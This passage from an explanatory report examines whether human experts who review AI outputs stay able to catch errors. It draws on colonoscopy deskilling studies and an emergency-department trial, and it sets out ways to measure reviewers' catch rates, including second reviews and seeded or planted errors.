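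The two sides partly have different workplaces in mind. An engineer who runs a small practice can turn down a project or extend a deadline, so the threat of losing a licence can change how carefully the firm checks its work. A doctor with a daily quota has much less control over their workload. The evidence that accountability improves checking is also weaker than supporters suggest, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' experiment.

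Abolishing the signer's responsibility would be a mistake, because employers would then have even less reason to listen when an expert asks for more time. A fairer rule would also hold the organisation responsible for the workload and the maker responsible for information the system does not show. NSPE takes a step in this direction by proposing that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

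Signatures could also be more specific. When several professionals certify the same work in North Carolina, each must note under the seal which part they are responsible for. A doctor could similarly record that they had checked every statement in an AI summary against its source but had not searched the full record for omissions. The next doctor would then know that the first doctor had not checked whether the summary left out an allergy, for example.

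## Whether reviewers stay able to catch errors, and how to measure it

An expert who checks a program's output well when the program is introduced may do so less well a few years later. If the program always does part of the task, the expert gets less practice at that part. An organisation that never tests its reviewers might not notice the decline until the program makes a serious mistake.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

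### How regular use could weaken unaided skill

The usual explanation is lack of practice. According to *Ontological deskilling*, researchers worry that doctors will use their skills less, leave some of the thinking to the software, and supervise tasks instead of doing them. Trainees would also have fewer chances to repeat a task and have someone correct them.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) that less practice isn't always harmful. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps could concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

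Doctors could also keep the skill but stop using it. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less carefully when it is off. This is as bad for the patient as losing the skill, but a reminder might fix the habit without the retraining that a lost skill needs.

### What a study has to compare

A doctor's results with the software reveal little about their skill without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a correct result can come from sound reasoning, from the AI's help, or from two errors that cancel out. Doctors tend to get more help with harder cases, so those who use the software most could do worse later simply because their cases are harder.

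A study therefore has to measure doctors' unaided performance before they start using the software and again afterwards, on comparable cases. It also needs a comparison group of similar doctors who never used it. If unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% in hospitals that adopt the software, and from 28% to 25% in hospitals that don't, half of the six-point fall in the adopting hospitals has some other cause.

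### Detection in four Polish centres

The letter by van de Sande and colleagues responded to a study with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study examined records from four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust.

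| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with a drop in all four centres. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

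The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and eight cancers compared with six previously. This is somewhat reassuring because these are the most dangerous growths, but they are too rare for the study to rule out a decline in detection.

Other changes at the centres could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have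 changed their habits instead.

The patients may also have differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects some differences to remain despite the adjustment, and notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The records also lacked a reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which often happens when an unusually good period ends.

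The results with AI on are another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20%. If nothing else had changed, doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with it. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the patients or the workload had changed, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the software on.

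Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If they are right, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But their study can't separate the two explanations, and they described the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents.

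### Detection in Norway after the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

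| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

For the experienced doctors, this result differs less from the Polish one than it seems to. The confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. The software hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may have relied on it too little for their own detection to suffer much.

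Other changes could hide a loss among the less experienced doctors. On average, they did their last set of colonoscopies 17 months after their first, and would normally have improved in that time. Their patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make a doctor more likely to find a polyp. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

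The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI may fade once doctors stop using it, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish one counted adenomas of any size. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny growths, both results could be correct.

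Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even less is known about people who learn the job with AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helps these doctors while they use it. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, but they compared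 only six doctors, and those who trained with AI may have been more talented by chance.

Taken together, the colonoscopy studies give a hospital reason to check its doctors' unaided performance, but not to assume that it has declined.

### Changes within a single shift

Performance can also change over a few hours. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of a language-model tool in a hospital emergency department, with 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor opened it also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

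Bad advice is unlikely to explain the decline in use, because expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the waiting room may also have been fuller later in the shift. The doctors were more willing to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they seem to have reserved it for cases where they expected it to help most. The trial tracked whether doctors opened the tool but not how carefully they checked its output, and that care could decline in the same way.

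A conference abstract from Montreal, *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, examined adenoma detection as well as use of the software. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three colonoscopies of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. The software's advantage therefore appeared only in the first three colonoscopies. Doctors may have tired of its prompts, since detection did not decline without AI. A hospital that looked only at the daily average would conclude that AI gives a moderate benefit all day.

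### Three reviewers who agree with the software 98% of the time

Organisations often start by counting how often reviewers accept the software's output. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and accept 980 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs received | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
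| C | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

All three reviewers have an agreement rate of 98%. Reviewer A makes no mistakes, B does only harm, and C never rejects a correct output but lets 80 errors through. As with override rates for alerts, the organisation has to split the figure by whether the output was right, measuring the share of wrong outputs and the share of right outputs that each reviewer rejects.

Logs of how long reviewers spend and which evidence they open make it easy to find reviews that can't have been thorough. If a reviewer approved most summaries within eight seconds and opened the patient's record for 3% of them, the reviewer can't have been looking for omissions. The logs are less useful for showing that a review was good, because a document can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. If managers set a target for opening documents, some reviewers will open them without reading.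 Splitting the logs by hour of the shift would show whether checking declines as people tire.

### Second reviews of accepted and unflagged cases

The organisation can look for errors among the accepted outputs by asking another expert to examine a random sample. This expert should not see the software's output or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence them. An expert who misses nothing and re-examines 200 of the 980 accepted cases should find no errors for A, about four for B and about 16 for C.

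A reviewer's 980 accepted outputs could include errors even if a sample of 200 contains none. If 13 of the 980 were wrong, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that the sample missed them all. A reviewer who had rejected 20 wrong outputs and accepted those 13 would have caught only about 60% of the errors.

The sample should include cases in which the software flagged nothing, because omission errors occur there. This takes a lot of work when problems are rare. In the opening example, with 1% prevalence, a second expert would have to re-examine about 900 unflagged cases to find one problem. An organisation can save effort by sampling more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

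Some hospitals already re-examine cases where the software and the human report disagree, as in the LungIMPACT trial. This is an efficient way to find errors that either of them caught, but it can't find errors that both missed. Similarly, the Kenyan review of AI Consult's red alerts couldn't find errors that the software hadn't flagged.

### Separate records with and without the software

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of real or simulated work with the AI off. The Polish centres' system of switching the software on and off by date routinely produces both figures. But if the software helps, patients seen on days when it is off lose that help. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known findings avoids this problem, but they may try harder when they know it is a test.

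Zhou describes a hospital that acted on such a comparison. Zhou's unit at Stanford routinely tracks each doctor's detection rates and the time they spend looking, and helps those with low rates. The unit tried detection software for three months but did not keep it, after doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it.

Detecting a decline in skill takes many cases. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A large department could collect that many, but a single doctor would need years. One doctor quoted by The Hospitalist says his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in a dataset as small as the Polish one.

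### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a fault that an organisation plants among the cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Seeding errors avoids the main difficulty of a second review, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to wait for rare errors to occur.

However, ten seeded errors are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate. The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate when a reviewer catches 80% of the seeded errors.

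| Seeded errors | Caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

A reviewer who catches eight out of ten errors may be excellent or may miss about half of all errors. Giving ten errors to each of 20 reviewers would measure the department's overall catch rate fairly precisely, but would still leave each reviewer's own rate uncertain.

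The range also accounts only for chance variation, and assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. For example, a missing allergy in a fluent summary is harder to notice than an invented fracture on a normal X-ray. Reviewers can also be good at catching one kind of error and bad at another, as in Bertović's experiment, so an organisation should report the catch rate for each kind separately. The test should also include correct outputs and count how many of them reviewers reject, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

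### Tests for nuclear inspectors

The nuclear industry has long tested inspectors on flawed specimens before they inspect welds in a power plant. The examiners already know the flaws, so they can count how many an inspector misses. This is a seeded-error test in which mistakes endanger nobody.

*Human Factors in Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2017), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that inspectors practise on flawed samples in a setting that resembles an ordinary office. In the plant, they wear protective clothing and work in heat, noise and radiation, often under time pressure and sometimes with a different instrument. Some welds are hard to reach. Under such stress, people may consider less of the evidence, settle on one explanation too early, or sacrifice accuracy for speed. Passing a test in good laboratory conditions may therefore overstate how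 well an inspector performs in the plant.

EPRI also reports that in the previous decade the industry had identified very few cases of qualified inspectors failing to carry out a qualified ultrasonic procedure correctly. This is encouraging, but the count can't include missed flaws that nobody has found since. EPRI considers simulators a promising way to prepare inspectors for real conditions.

A hospital could build a similar test from old cases with known outcomes, showing reviewers a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs. To avoid the office problem, it could give the test on the usual screens, at the usual pace and near the end of a shift. It would also need to set the pass mark carefully. If reviewers had to catch eight errors out of ten, someone who normally catches 60% would pass about one time in six, and nearly one time in three if they could take the test twice.

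### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work measures their everyday checking better than a formal test does, because they can't prepare for it. Researchers have already done something similar with screening mammograms. But planting errors in live work has drawbacks.

Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 AI outputs a year, of which 100 are wrong, and plants 200 more errors to test its reviewers. If the reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, they will miss 40. The hospital must intercept all of these before anyone prescribes a drug based on them or another system copies the false information. Using old cases under invented names for the test is safer than using false statements about current patients, because no one's treatment depends on the old cases. The hospital must still keep them out of real records and statistics.

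Reviewing the 200 extra cases would also take about 17 hours at five minutes each, while real patients wait. The extra cases would triple the number of errors reviewers see. People find rare targets harder to spot, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than the normal one. Planting fewer errors would reduce the risk and the distortion but make the result less precise.

Staff may resent being tricked, or dismiss a strange but genuine result as another test. A hospital should tell them in advance that it plants errors, without saying when, and soon afterwards show them the ones they missed. It should also be slow to punish anyone for a low score, because ten errors reveal little about one person. When an output could cause serious harm within minutes, such as an alarm in a control room or a dose for a patient in intensive care, it is better to plant errors in a simulator.
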